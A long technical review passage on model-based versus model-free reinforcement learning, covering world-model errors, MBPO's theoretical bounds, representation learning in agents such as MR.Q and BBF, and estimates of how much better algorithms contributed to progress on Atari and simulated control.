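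van Hasselt and colleagues show that this can happen even with a perfect model. Their example resembles the earlier one with two states valued at w and 2w, but with a discount of 0.99. If both states are equally likely to come next, the algebra gives a threshold of about 68%: once the first state makes up more than that share of the training samples, w moves away from zero.

They then tested the idea by comparing SimPLe, the agent that learned Atari games inside its own simulation, with a Rainbow agent retuned for small amounts of data. The main changes were to update Rainbow at every step instead of every fourth and to use 20-step returns instead of three-step ones. Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps of play, finished about 25% higher at 100,000, and scored higher in 17 of the 26 games. It trained on 3.2 million replayed transitions, while SimPLe used 15.2 million imagined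 ones. The other retuned Rainbow, mentioned earlier, only tied with SimPLe.

This is good evidence that SimPLe's imagined data had no special advantage. It is weaker evidence against DreamerV3, whose longer imagined sequences follow its current policy and are not in the replay buffer. DreamerV3 also continues from imagined states and uses multi-step returns, two of the remedies that van Hasselt and colleagues suggest for instability. It beat SPR, which relies on replay, on Atari 100k. But BBF, a descendant of SPR, later scored about twice as high as DreamerV3 on the same benchmark, so agents can learn from two hours of play without imagined experience.

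van Hasselt and colleagues expected models to be more useful for choosing actions in the current situation, which a buffer probably doesn't contain. Errors do less damage there. If the model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, the agent goes to look for it and collects exactly the experience needed to correct the model. In a small maze with four rooms, agents that searched further ahead needed fewer steps to finish their episodes.

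They also proposed imagining backwards, from a real state to one that might have come before it. A bad prediction then changes the value of a state that may not exist, instead of corrupting the value of a real one. In the same maze, this was faster than imagining forwards, at least early in training.

### What shapes Dreamer's features?

In the DreamerV3 ablations mentioned earlier, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reconstruction errors or the reward and value errors from changing the world model's features. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction, which doesn't use the reward.

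That result is unusual, since most earlier agents learned their features from rewards and values. It also makes pretraining more attractive, because a model can learn features by reconstructing video from any source, an approach Dreamer 4 later used. But the result doesn't show that better features matter more than imagined experience, because Dreamer's actor learns from imagined sequences of these same features, and poor features would spoil that experience too.

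Not every agent needs reconstruction. When Hamrick and colleagues added it to MuZero, the model became slightly more accurate but the pattern of results did not change. MuZero had plenty of data in those experiments, whereas EfficientZero had only two hours of play and benefited from an extra prediction loss. Such losses may therefore matter most when rewards provide little information.

### Predicting without planning

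A cleaner test is to give a model-free agent the prediction loss and nothing else. SPR (self-predictive representations) does this with Rainbow. An encoder turns each observation into features, and a small dynamics model predicts the features of later observations from the actions taken. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the loss, which in compact form is

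$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos\left(q(\hat y_{t+k}),\, \tilde y_{t+k}\right)$$

Here ŷ is the prediction for k steps ahead, ỹ is a separate target encoder's output for the real later observation, and q is a learned linear map between them. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The agent never uses the dynamics model to choose an action or generate experience.

SPR set a new record on Atari 100k. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) reports that either prediction or data augmentation alone was enough for SPR to beat the previous best agent. Data augmentation, which trains the network on slightly altered images, is much simpler than prediction.

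*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea further with MR.Q. This algorithm builds on TD3, an off-policy actor-critic method that, like SAC, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. MR.Q adds an encoder that turns a state and an action into features z. The encoder learns by predicting the reward, the next state's features and whether the episode ends, over five steps. The actor and critics use these features, but only the prediction errors train the encoder.

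Their argument for this starts with a critic that is linear in the features, so that Q(s, a) = zᵀw. Let w_r be the weights that best predict the reward from z, and W the matrix that best predicts the next features. Rolling this small model forward forever gives

$$w = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, W^t\, w_r$$

and Fujimoto and colleagues prove, building on earlier work, that ordinary TD learning has the same solution. In the toy environment, give each state-action pair its own feature. Waiting in S earns 0 and leads the coin-tosser to an even mix of taking and waiting in M, worth 3 and 0. The model's answer is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, the same value that a model-free critic would reach. In this linear setting a model gives the critic no extra accuracy, but features that predict rewards and later features well will also represent values well.

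Unlike the agent in the theory, MR.Q uses nonlinear critics. When Fujimoto and colleagues made them linear, MR.Q's score on Gym, a set of simulated walking and running tasks, fell from 1.46 to 0.29. The proof is a reason to try predictive features, but it doesn't explain how well MR.Q performs.

All 118 tasks used the same settings. The table gives mean scores. Gym scores are scaled so that TD3 scores 1. DMC, the DeepMind Control Suite, is a larger set of simulated robot tasks, each scored out of 1,000.

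| Benchmark | MR.Q | TD-MPC2 | DreamerV3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym, 5 tasks | 1.46 | 1.04 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| DMC from body sensors, 28 tasks | 835 | 783 | 530 | 254 |
| DMC from images, 28 tasks | 602 | 492 | 463 | 110 |
| Atari, 57 games, 10 million frames | 2.54 | not tested | 3.74 | −0.09 |

MR.Q, which never plans or generates imagined experience, therefore beat both leading world-model agents on simulated control. But on the body-sensor tasks, its entire lead over TD-MPC2 comes from four tasks with a simulated dog. On the other 24, TD-MPC2 averages 844 and MR.Q averages 836.

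DreamerV3 scored clearly higher on Atari, with a median of 1.25 against 0.96. But it also had 40 times as many parameters, so this comparison doesn't show how much of its lead comes from imagined experience.

Training the encoder through prediction improved MR.Q's scores considerably, but it does not explain the whole difference between MR.Q and TD-MPC2. The most useful evidence is an ablation in which the encoder learned from the critics' errors instead. MR.Q's score fell by 0.56 on Gym and by about 190 points on DMC with body-sensor inputs, which would put it below TD-MPC2 on both. On DMC with image inputs, it lost only about 70 points and would still have been ahead.

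### Tests from 2026

In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) compared agents that learn many tasks at once. They tested MR.Q against Newt, a recent agent that plans with a world model shared across hundreds of tasks. With 200 tasks, MR.Q learned faster, scoring 0.11 against Newt's 0.08 after 2 million steps, but their final scores were about the same. After 200,000 more training steps on each of 28 new tasks, MR.Q averaged 0.62 and Newt 0.55.

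Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that representation learning, not planning, is the main reason such agents scale. That is hard to accept in full, because plain TD3, which they trained as a control without the encoder or any prediction, matched or beat Newt in all four groups of tasks where they tried it. TD3 has neither planning nor predictive features, so beating Newt is weak evidence for predictive features. MR.Q's better results than TD3 in three of the four groups are stronger evidence. They also added predictive features to PPO on two robot tasks, which improved its performance at every network size, while plain PPO gained little or nothing from a larger network.

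The opposite experiment is to give MR.Q a planner, which is easy because MR.Q already learns everything a planner needs. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) added TD-MPC2's search, which looks three steps ahead. Scott Fujimoto worked on this study as well as on MR.Q and the comparison with Newt. Here the DMC scores are divided by 1,000, and HumanoidBench is a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, with or without detailed hands.

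| Agent | Plans | Gym | DMC | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | no | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Adding search to MR.Q without other changes more than halved its score on Gym. Its model was about as accurate as that of TD-MPC2, which benefits from search on nearly all of the DMC tasks tested. Chang and colleagues traced the drop to the critics, which are trained on the assumption that the policy will choose the next action. Search picks actions that the policy would not, so the critics' value estimates become too high, much as in the breadth-first search that made MuZero fail.

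MRS.Q, the repaired version, trains ten critics and always uses the lowest estimate, both for training targets and inside the search. It gained little or nothing on Gym and DMC, but nearly doubled MR.Q's score on the humanoid with hands. Some of that gain may come from the extra critics and a few other changes rather than from search. But search without those changes had already raised the score from 0.31 to 0.38, so planning seems to help on this benchmark.

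Small differences in these tables are not very reliable. TD-MPC2 scores 0.41 on Gym here but 1.04 in the earlier MR.Q comparison, although both tests ran for a million steps.

Chang and colleagues also explain why planners rarely look far ahead. If only one of ten actions at each step leads towards a reward and the other nine make it unreachable, a planner that tries 1,000 random action sequences has a 63% chance of finding the right three-step sequence. For ten steps, the chance falls to one in ten million, even with a perfect model. A policy that suggests sensible actions improves these odds, so a planner depends on the model-free parts of the agent.

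### Where planning still wins

On standard control tasks, whether an agent is classed as model-based or model-free is now a poor guide to its performance. MR.Q contains a usable world model and, like BBF, counts as model-free only because of how it uses its predictions. The model-based agents TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 look only a few steps ahead and use a critic to estimate the rewards beyond that. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that the representation may be the most valuable part of model-based learning, even in agents that plan. The evidence for walking and running robots mostly supports this view.

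In Go, MuZero needed search both to learn and to play well. In simulated control, Acrobot and the humanoid with hands are the clearest cases where planning seems to help. On Atari 100k, EfficientZero V2, which plans, has a higher median score than BBF, which doesn't plan, but the two agents differ in too many other ways to credit search alone.

It is still unclear why world models help on long tasks with rare rewards. DreamerV3 found diamonds in Minecraft when PPO, Rainbow and IMPALA did not, but none of those three had a prediction loss, so DreamerV3's advantage could come from imagined experience, better features or both. MR.Q would be a natural agent to try, but Fujimoto and colleagues say it is not equipped for hard exploration or tasks that require memory, and Minecraft involves both.

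## When do errors in a world model cancel its benefits?

Planning helped on a few tasks and hurt on others, partly because every learned model has errors. A small error in one predicted step does little harm by itself, but an agent that plans or trains inside a model uses each prediction as the input for the next, so errors can grow. The agent also looks for the actions with the highest predicted return, which leads it towards situations where the model overestimates the return.

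### How small errors grow

Suppose each prediction is off by at most ε, and a gap between two states grows by a factor of at most L per step. After two imagined steps, the first error has grown to Lε and the second prediction has added another ε. After H steps the total is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \cdots + L^{H-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the same rate of growth and calls the effect *compounding error*. The table shows the limit for a one-step error of 0.01.

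| Growth factor L | 1 step | 5 steps | 15 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 11.6 |

At five steps the three cases are hard to tell apart. At 50 steps, a model with L = 1.1 may be useless, even though its one-step predictions are as good as the others'. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes tasks with a lot of physical contact as especially difficult, because a tiny difference in position determines whether a hand touches an object.

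A good encoder can slow the growth of prediction errors. *SkyJEPA* (2026), which trains world models for quadrotor drones, found that errors built up more slowly when the model predicted learned features than when it predicted the drone's physical state.

### How an optimiser finds the mistakes

Suppose the model of the toy environment is correct except that it predicts a reward of 5 for "wait" in M, when the true reward is 0. A planner using this model calculates a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for "wait, wait" and 2.7 for "wait, take", so it chooses "wait, wait" and receives 0.

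An agent that trains in imagination gets worse gradually. For the coin-tosser, the model predicts a return of 2.3 from S, but the true value is 1.175. As training makes "wait, wait" more likely, the predicted return rises to 4.5 and the real one falls to 0. When training raises the predicted return but lowers the real one, it is called *model exploitation*.

This can happen even if the errors do not favour optimism. Suppose 1,000 plans are all worth exactly 0, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The average estimate is close to 0, but the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is typically above 3. The more plans the agent compares, the further the highest estimate tends to be above the plan's true value.

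The most direct remedy is to collect new data with the current policy. Once the agent waits in M and gets nothing, it has the experience it needs to correct the model. This requires real interaction, which the model was supposed to save, and the mistake may be expensive on a real robot. The remedy also works better for overestimates than for underestimates. If the model predicted 0 for "take" in M, the agent would take the 1 in S every time and never visit M to discover the error.

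### The MBPO bound

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, worked out how much a policy has to improve inside a model before it is certain to improve in reality. Write η for a policy's true return and η̂ for its return in the model. Then

$$\eta[\pi] \ge \hat\eta[\pi] - \frac{2 r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bigl(\gamma\,\epsilon_m + 2\,\epsilon_\pi\bigr)$$

Here r_max is the largest possible reward, ε_m is the model's error on data from the policy that collected it, and ε_π is how far the new policy has moved from that one. Both ε_m and ε_π are measured as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The real return is at least the return under the model minus a penalty that grows with the model's error and with the change in the policy.

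With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1, an unchanged policy and a model error of only 1%, the penalty is 198, while no policy can earn more than 100. The penalty is this large because its denominator contains a squared term. That term appears because the imagined episodes run to the end, so errors accumulate over the whole horizon.

The remedy is to start each imagined rollout from a real state in the replay buffer, follow the current policy for k steps and stop. If ε_m′ is the model's error under the *current* policy, the bound simplifies to

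$$\eta[\pi] \ge \eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi] - 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

where η^branch is the return under this scheme. The first term arises because older policies chose the starting states, and it shrinks as the rollout gets longer. The second is the model's error, and it grows.

Algebra shows that, by this measure, a model is worth using for even one imagined step exactly when its error, ε_m′, is smaller than the policy change, ε_π. With γ = 0.99, the best number of imagined steps is 11 when the model error is 10% below the policy change, and 69 when it is half the policy change.

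Calculating these lengths requires knowing ε_m′. When Janner and colleagues bounded it pessimistically from the old data, the best rollout length was always zero. They instead justified using the model with measurements, which showed that models trained on more data lost less accuracy as the policy moved away from the one that collected the data. The theory therefore allows short rollouts but can't be used to choose their length.

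Janner and colleagues' algorithm, MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), runs 400 short model rollouts for every real step and trains SAC on the resulting data. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, it reached in 300,000 steps the score that plain SAC reached in 3 million. On the one-legged Hopper, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but using single-step rollouts throughout kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, even though they judged the model accurate enough for that length, and at 500 steps learning broke down. SAC with a similar number of updates but no model-generated data learned only slightly faster than usual.

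They also checked for exploitation on Hopper, and found that a policy's return in the model closely followed its real return.

Like DreamerV3's 16-step trajectories, short rollouts rely on the critic to estimate the rest of the return. If the critic is wrong, the agent has replaced bias from the model with bias from the critic. Short rollouts also do not remove errors in single steps. In the toy environment, a one-step rollout from S never reaches the false reward of 5, but the buffer also contains M, and one imagined step from M passes that reward to the critic.

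### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

To catch errors of that kind, many agents train several models on the same data and compare their predictions, which should differ more where data are scarce. MBPO trains seven models and picks one at random for each prediction, so a policy cannot exploit the errors of any single model.

An agent can also subtract a penalty for disagreement between models. Suppose five models predict rewards of 6, 5, 4, 4 and 1 for waiting in M. The average is 4, which still beats the 3 for taking. Subtracting the standard deviation, about 1.7, leaves 2.3, so the agent takes. This method requires training five models, and if waiting really does yield 4, a cautious agent might keep taking and never find out. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) presents MACURA, an algorithm that instead uses uncertainty to limit the length of each rollout so that it stays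 where the model is reliable.

Disagreement between models reveals an error only if they don't all make the same one. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) reported what turned out to be an example in *Stealing That Free Lunch*. They confirmed that MBPO beats SAC on six tasks from Gym, the suite MBPO's inventors had used. Then they ran MBPO with the same settings on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine. On six of these tasks, MBPO never improved on a random policy, although SAC learned all six. Their version of MBPO used imagined rollouts of only one step, so compounding error was not the cause.

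They concluded that the gap was fundamental, and that modern techniques could not close it. Their own follow-up undid much of that conclusion. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, traced the failures to two details of how MBPO trains its models:

- Each network predicts the next state and the reward together, and the reward's scale was badly matched to the state's. The networks neglected the reward and predicted values near zero. Since 95% of the training data were imagined, the critic learned that nothing was worth much.
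- The networks predict the *change* in the state instead of the new state itself. On these tasks that made their predictions far more uncertain.

Fixing both problems let MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where, by their later count, MBPO had failed. Fixing only one was not enough. They also tested MACURA and M2AC, which filters and penalises uncertain predictions, on a task in which a humanoid must stand up. Both methods failed without the two fixes and learned with them, so discarding uncertain predictions does not help when the training method degrades every model in the ensemble.

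Model error does not fully explain MBPO's poor results either. The first study replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which makes no errors. MBPO could then learn tasks it had failed before, but on four of six tasks it still did not consistently beat SAC. This may be partly because MBPO makes 20 updates per real step, which can reduce a network's ability to keep learning. Periodically resetting the actor and critic helped MBPO on three tasks, but SAC with the same resets did better on most of them.

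### Good predictions, bad decisions

A world model is usually trained to predict the next observation, but the agent uses it to choose actions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and tested how much it matters. They trained 1,000 models of a pole on a cart and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. For each model, they compared the likelihood it gave to real transitions with the reward a planner earned with it.

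Agents tended to earn more reward when their models assigned higher likelihood to an expert's data, though there were many exceptions. There was no clear trend between reward and likelihood on data from the whole range of possible states. That makes sense, because an agent that is playing well never reaches most of those states.

They also attacked a model by adjusting only its last layer, about 1% of its weights, to make the planner do badly on the pole task. The planner's score fell from 176 to 98, while the model's likelihood rose slightly. Ordinary training may not produce such models, because the attack searched for a worst case, but the result shows that a high likelihood score doesn't rule them out.

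Lambert and colleagues also tried to remedy this by giving more weight to errors near the best trajectory. The planner then learned from less data, but the method requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. If the weighting was too narrow, the planner had no accurate predictions once it drifted off course. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) makes the related point that a model accurate only around the current policy is often fine for a single task but becomes a disadvantage when the environment changes.

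### MuZero away from its own policy

MuZero avoids the mismatch by training its model to predict rewards, values and policies instead of observations. He et al. tested whether such a model can evaluate policies other than the one that collected its training data. An agent needs a model that can do this if planning is to improve on its current policy.

The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and saved each agent at several stages. They then compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real environment gave.

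The models' predictions for the agent's own policy were nearly perfect over short horizons, but the errors grew steadily up to the longest horizon tested, ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their data. Next, He and colleagues tested every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training also gave inaccurate evaluations of the same agent's later, better policies.

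To see how this affects planning, they removed the policy's guidance from the tree search, so that it tried all actions evenly. They also replaced the critic's estimates with the results of random play inside the model, over up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. This unguided search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but far less well than the same search with a perfect model. With the policy's guidance restored, search did modestly better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

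This test is harsher than normal use of MuZero. When the search also used MuZero's critic, planning clearly beat the policy alone in all three games. Model errors also mattered little in tests by Hamrick et al., probably because the policy normally steers the search towards familiar actions, where the model is accurate. He et al. confirmed this in Cart Pole, where guided searches had smaller model errors than unguided ones. The guidance acts as an uncertainty penalty that needs no ensemble, but it shares that penalty's drawback, because a search that stays near the current policy will rarely find a very different plan.

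### Errors in the dynamics and errors in the reward

A model used for imagined training makes two kinds of prediction, the next state and the reward. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separated their effects. For environments without randomness, they proved that a policy's return in the model differs from its true return J by at most

$$|J - \hat J| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\epsilon_{\text{rew}} + \frac{m\gamma L_r}{1-m\gamma L_f}\,\epsilon_{\text{dyn}}\right), \qquad m = 1 + L_\pi$$

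where ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest one-step errors in the reward and the next state. L_f, L_r and L_π say how strongly the next state, the reward and the policy's action can react to a small change in their inputs.

An error in the predicted reward affects only the step where it occurs, while an error in the predicted state carries into every later prediction. With γ = 0.9, L_f = L_r = 1 and a policy that always takes the same action (L_π = 0), the bound multiplies reward errors by 10 and state errors by 90. Raising L_f to 1.1 increases the multiplier for state errors to 900. If γ is also raised to 0.99, the bound no longer applies, because it requires mγL_f to be below 1. The bound therefore doesn't cover the environments where errors grow fastest.

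The bound held in all 525 small test systems that Timor and colleagues built, but it was typically 29 times too large in one group and 286 times too large in the other. It is therefore more useful for identifying which factors matter than for making numerical predictions.

They also measured how quickly each error shrinks with more data, in an artificial environment made of random neural networks. Ten times the data cut the squared reward error by about 89%, but the squared state error by only about 22%. This difference is plausible because a reward is one number and the state had twelve, but it is not a general law, since both errors fell at almost the same rate in a set of simpler linear systems in the same paper.

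The effect of reward errors on the trained policy depends mostly on whether they average out. Suppose the observed reward for waiting in M is +5 half the time and −5 the other half. Timor and colleagues proved that such noise leaves the REINFORCE update correct on average, so the agent needs more rollouts but still learns to take. A constant error of +5 is a bias, which more rollouts can't remove. Imagined training is prone to this problem because a learned reward function makes the same error every time for a given state and action. The proof is therefore reassuring about noisy labels from people or sensors, but much less so about a network's own errors.

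### When longer rollouts pay off

Two recent results go against the sensible default of short rollouts. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) studies agents that learn from a fixed dataset and so cannot collect fresh data to correct their models. Such agents usually rely on short rollouts or penalties, but the paper's agent uses long rollouts and no explicit penalty. It limits errors by training 100 models, where five would be more usual, and by normalising the signals inside each network. The normalisation caps how far an imagined state can drift per step, so the limit on the error grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially. The main drawback is the extra computation, though the models can train in parallel.

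*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found that robot policies improved as imagined rollouts became longer, up to the longest length tested. This is probably because the robot gets a reward only when it completes the task. A short rollout from an early state contains only zero rewards, so even a perfectly accurate one gives the policy little to learn from. The result depends on a model trained to stay stable over many steps. When the researchers replayed 100 recorded actions in a rival model, its predictions began to drift after 50 steps in several cases, and by step 100 they were badly corrupted in all three recordings of the longest tasks.

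## How much did better algorithms contribute on games and simulated control?

In 2021, Dorner tracked how much experience each new agent needed to reach a fixed score in Atari games and with simulated robots. This is one way to find out how fast the field has improved and why, which ranking agents by their scores doesn't show.

### Dorner's measurements

Dorner took the data from training curves in published papers, without rerunning any experiments. For each curve, Dorner read off how many samples the agent needed to reach the chosen score. Dorner then noted the best sample efficiency that any agent had reached by the date of each new paper, and fitted an exponential curve to those records. For example, if the fewest frames needed fell from 200 million to 50 million in 22 months, efficiency would have doubled twice, or once every 11 months.

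| Task | Score to reach | Doubling time of sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, 57 games | DQN's median | 11 months |
| Atari, 57 games | median of C51, a 2017 successor to DQN | 18 months |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot, from simulation states | 2,000 points | 9 months |
| Walker Walk, a walking robot, from images | 400 points | 5 months |

The doubling time depends on the task and the target. It ranged from 10 to 18 months on Atari, from 5 to 24 months on control tasks where the agent receives the simulator's state, and from 4 to 9 months on those where it receives only images.

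Laboratories used increasing amounts of data to reach higher scores, even as agents needed less data to match earlier results. The largest number of frames used per game rose 450-fold, from DQN's 200 million in 2015 to 90 billion in 2020. At normal speed, those totals equal about 39 days and more than 47 years of play.

Dorner separated the two trends by comparing the best median score at any amount of data with the best score among agents that used 200 million frames. The first doubled about every 12 months and the second about every 23. At those rates, the score would rise 32-fold over five years without a limit on data and sixfold with one, so the extra data would account for a factor of about five. On a logarithmic scale, roughly half of the progress came from using more samples. The other half came from better algorithms and more computation, and Dorner's data are not enough to separate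 the effects of those two.

The estimate of one half is rough because it rests on a small number of record-setting agents, which makes both growth rates uncertain. It also relies on doublings of the score, which Dorner's main method avoids. The two halves are not independent either. Dorner doubted that DQN would have improved at all with billions of frames, so part of the gain from more data depended on algorithms that could use it.

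The doubling times also have problems. Dorner could not retune old agents to learn from less data, and most of their inventors had cared only about the final score. If researchers later began to care about using less data, some of the measured progress reflects that change of interest. Training curves also often peaked below the scores reported in the same papers, especially for DQN, which may make later agents look better by comparison. For the tasks with images, the records began only in 2018. The trend for Walker Walk cannot continue indefinitely because, as Dorner points out, extending it would have an agent learning to walk from a single sample within six and a half years.

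### Rainbow's six components

The records on Atari include many descendants of DQN, and their history shows what an algorithmic improvement usually looks like. DQN learns action values by reducing the squared error

$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{target}}(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)^2$$

on steps drawn from its replay buffer, where Q_target is an older copy of the network. *Rainbow* (2017) combined six changes to this procedure that researchers had mostly proposed separately:

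- *Double Q-learning* uses one network to pick the best next action and the other to evaluate it, which reduces overestimation.
- *Prioritised replay* draws steps with large errors more often.
- The *dueling architecture* splits the network into one branch for the state's value and one for each action's advantage.
- *Multi-step learning* replaces the one-step target with an n-step return.
- *Distributional learning* predicts the probabilities of different returns instead of only their average.
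- *Noisy networks* add learned random noise to the weights, so that the agent explores.

With all six ideas combined, the median score on 57 games rose from DQN's 79% of the human score to 223%. In the ablation, removing multi-step learning or prioritised replay hurt performance most, while removing double Q-learning or the dueling architecture made little difference to the median. Both of the latter had improved plain DQN, which suggests that some of the six ideas overlap, so their separate gains do not add up.

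*Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (Schmidt and Schmied, 2021) modified Rainbow to reach nearly the original's median score with a twentieth of the data, in 7.5 hours on one graphics processor.

### Giving the old algorithm the same chance

As earlier sections described, a retuned Rainbow matched SimPLe, the 2019 agent that learned inside a simulated game. Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, counted how many training updates each method makes per step in the real game, and estimated that SimPLe's imagined experience raises that ratio by a factor of 126. The baselines in SimPLe's paper got no comparable increase, which matters for any claim about algorithmic progress.

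Kaiser and colleagues had tuned their Rainbow baseline, but only on Pong. They tried 12 combinations of settings, none with more than one update per step, and ran them for a million steps, although the comparison was at 100,000. The tuned agent did worse than random play in Kangaroo. When Kielak let Rainbow make eight updates per step, it beat the older baseline in all 26 games. In Freeway, where SimPLe had shown its largest advantage, Kielak's Rainbow scored 25 and SimPLe 16.7. Kielak's agent trained in under a day, while SimPLe took more than three weeks.

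The same thing happened with a model-free method called Episodic Backward Update, which replays whole episodes from end to start. It had beaten standard DQN in 20 of the 25 games that Kielak tested, but it beat a DQN with one update per step in only 14 of them.

Kielak's experiments show that extra updates alone are enough to produce gains about as large as those of the new methods. Kielak concluded that the new methods owed their gains to the extra updates, which goes slightly beyond this evidence because SimPLe might have got its gains in some other way. Even so, a laboratory choosing between SimPLe and extra updates in 2020 had no reason to train a world model.

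This also affects measurements of progress. Dorner notes that the two most data-efficient records from 2019 were essentially Rainbow, an agent from 2017, with different settings. The algorithm could probably have learned that fast two years earlier if someone had run it with those settings.

### From Rainbow to BBF

Rainbow's descendants kept improving on Atari 100k, the benchmark that allows two hours of play. Schwarzer and colleagues give these results, where the interquartile mean is 1 for a human tester:

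| Agent | Main change | Interquartile mean | Games above human, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER | Rainbow, retuned for little data | 0.18 | 2 |
| SPR | adds a prediction loss and altered images | 0.34 | 6 |
| SR-SPR | adds periodic resets and more updates per step | 0.63 | 9 |
| BBF | adds a larger network and new schedules | 1.05 | 12 |

DER is van Hasselt and colleagues' retuned version of Rainbow. Resets help because a network trained many times on a few early steps overfits to them and then learns poorly from later ones. SR-SPR therefore resets its network at regular intervals, replacing the weights in the last layers with random values and moving those in the earlier layers 20% of the way towards random values. The agent keeps its replay buffer, so it quickly relearns what it lost.

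BBF moves the earlier layers 50% of the way. Its other changes are equally modest:

- A 15-layer network, four times the usual width, replaces the three-layer one from DQN.
- After each reset, the number of real rewards in the learning target shrinks from ten to three. Long returns spread rewards quickly, and short ones are more accurate in the end.
- Over the same period, the discount rises from 0.97 to 0.997, so the agent learns about near rewards first.
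- Weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, limits overfitting.
- A slowly changing copy of the network provides the targets, as in DQN. SPR had done without one.
- The noisy networks are gone. Removing this part of Rainbow had no significant effect on the score, and keeping it would have multiplied the computation per pass by 2.5.

The benefit of a larger network depends on BBF's other components. SR-SPR's score peaks at one or two times the normal width and collapses beyond that, while BBF's keeps improving up to four times. BBF's score also drops substantially without the prediction loss it inherited from SPR.

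Schwarzer and colleagues tested whether BBF's small changes, tuned on 26 Atari games, would carry over to 29 others. Each change helped there too, generally by more than on the original 26. They also ran BBF with *sticky actions*, where the game repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of using its new one, and the scores hardly changed.

BBF makes it possible to extend Dorner's trend. The BBF paper reports that after two hours of play, BBF performs about as well as DQN does with 500 times as much data. Elsewhere it gives DQN's figure as 256 hours of play, or about 140 times as much. Over the eight years between the two agents, these figures imply that sample efficiency doubled every 11 to 14 months, which is within Dorner's range for Atari. But BBF also makes far more updates per step than DQN, on a much deeper network. Part of its sample efficiency therefore comes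 from extra computation, which DQN could not have used without resets and the other changes.

### Details that decide results

Other improvements appear only in the code, not in the papers' descriptions of their methods. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that such code-level additions produced most of PPO's gain over its predecessor, TRPO. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, PPO did equally well in their tests without clipping, which it uses to limit policy changes, and TRPO caught up with PPO once it had the same additions.

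"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" had reported the opposite, that performance collapsed without clipping or any other limit on policy changes. Both results can be true if the additions also keep the policy from changing too fast. In that case clipping, the paper's main idea, is one of several ways to keep updates stable and explains less of PPO's success than readers assumed.

*Advantage normalisation* is a typical detail. Before each update, the program subtracts the batch's mean advantage and divides by its standard deviation:

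$$\tilde A_t = \frac{\hat A_t - \mu_A}{\sigma_A + \epsilon}$$

In the toy environment, the two actions in state S have advantages of +0.175 and −0.175. In a batch with equal numbers of each, normalisation turns them into +1 and −1, which makes the update almost six times as large. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that many PPO programs compute the mean and standard deviation over small portions of the batch, which makes both noisy.

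Other details are closer to mistakes. The *Survey* singles out the handling of episodes cut off by a time limit. Two implementations of PPO can differ in the one line of code that does this. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, with a discount of 0.99, so that standing indefinitely is worth 100. If the simulator stops after 1,000 steps and the program treats this as a fall, the critic's target for the last state is 1 instead of 100. The critic then learns that standing there is nearly worthless, even though the robot never fell.

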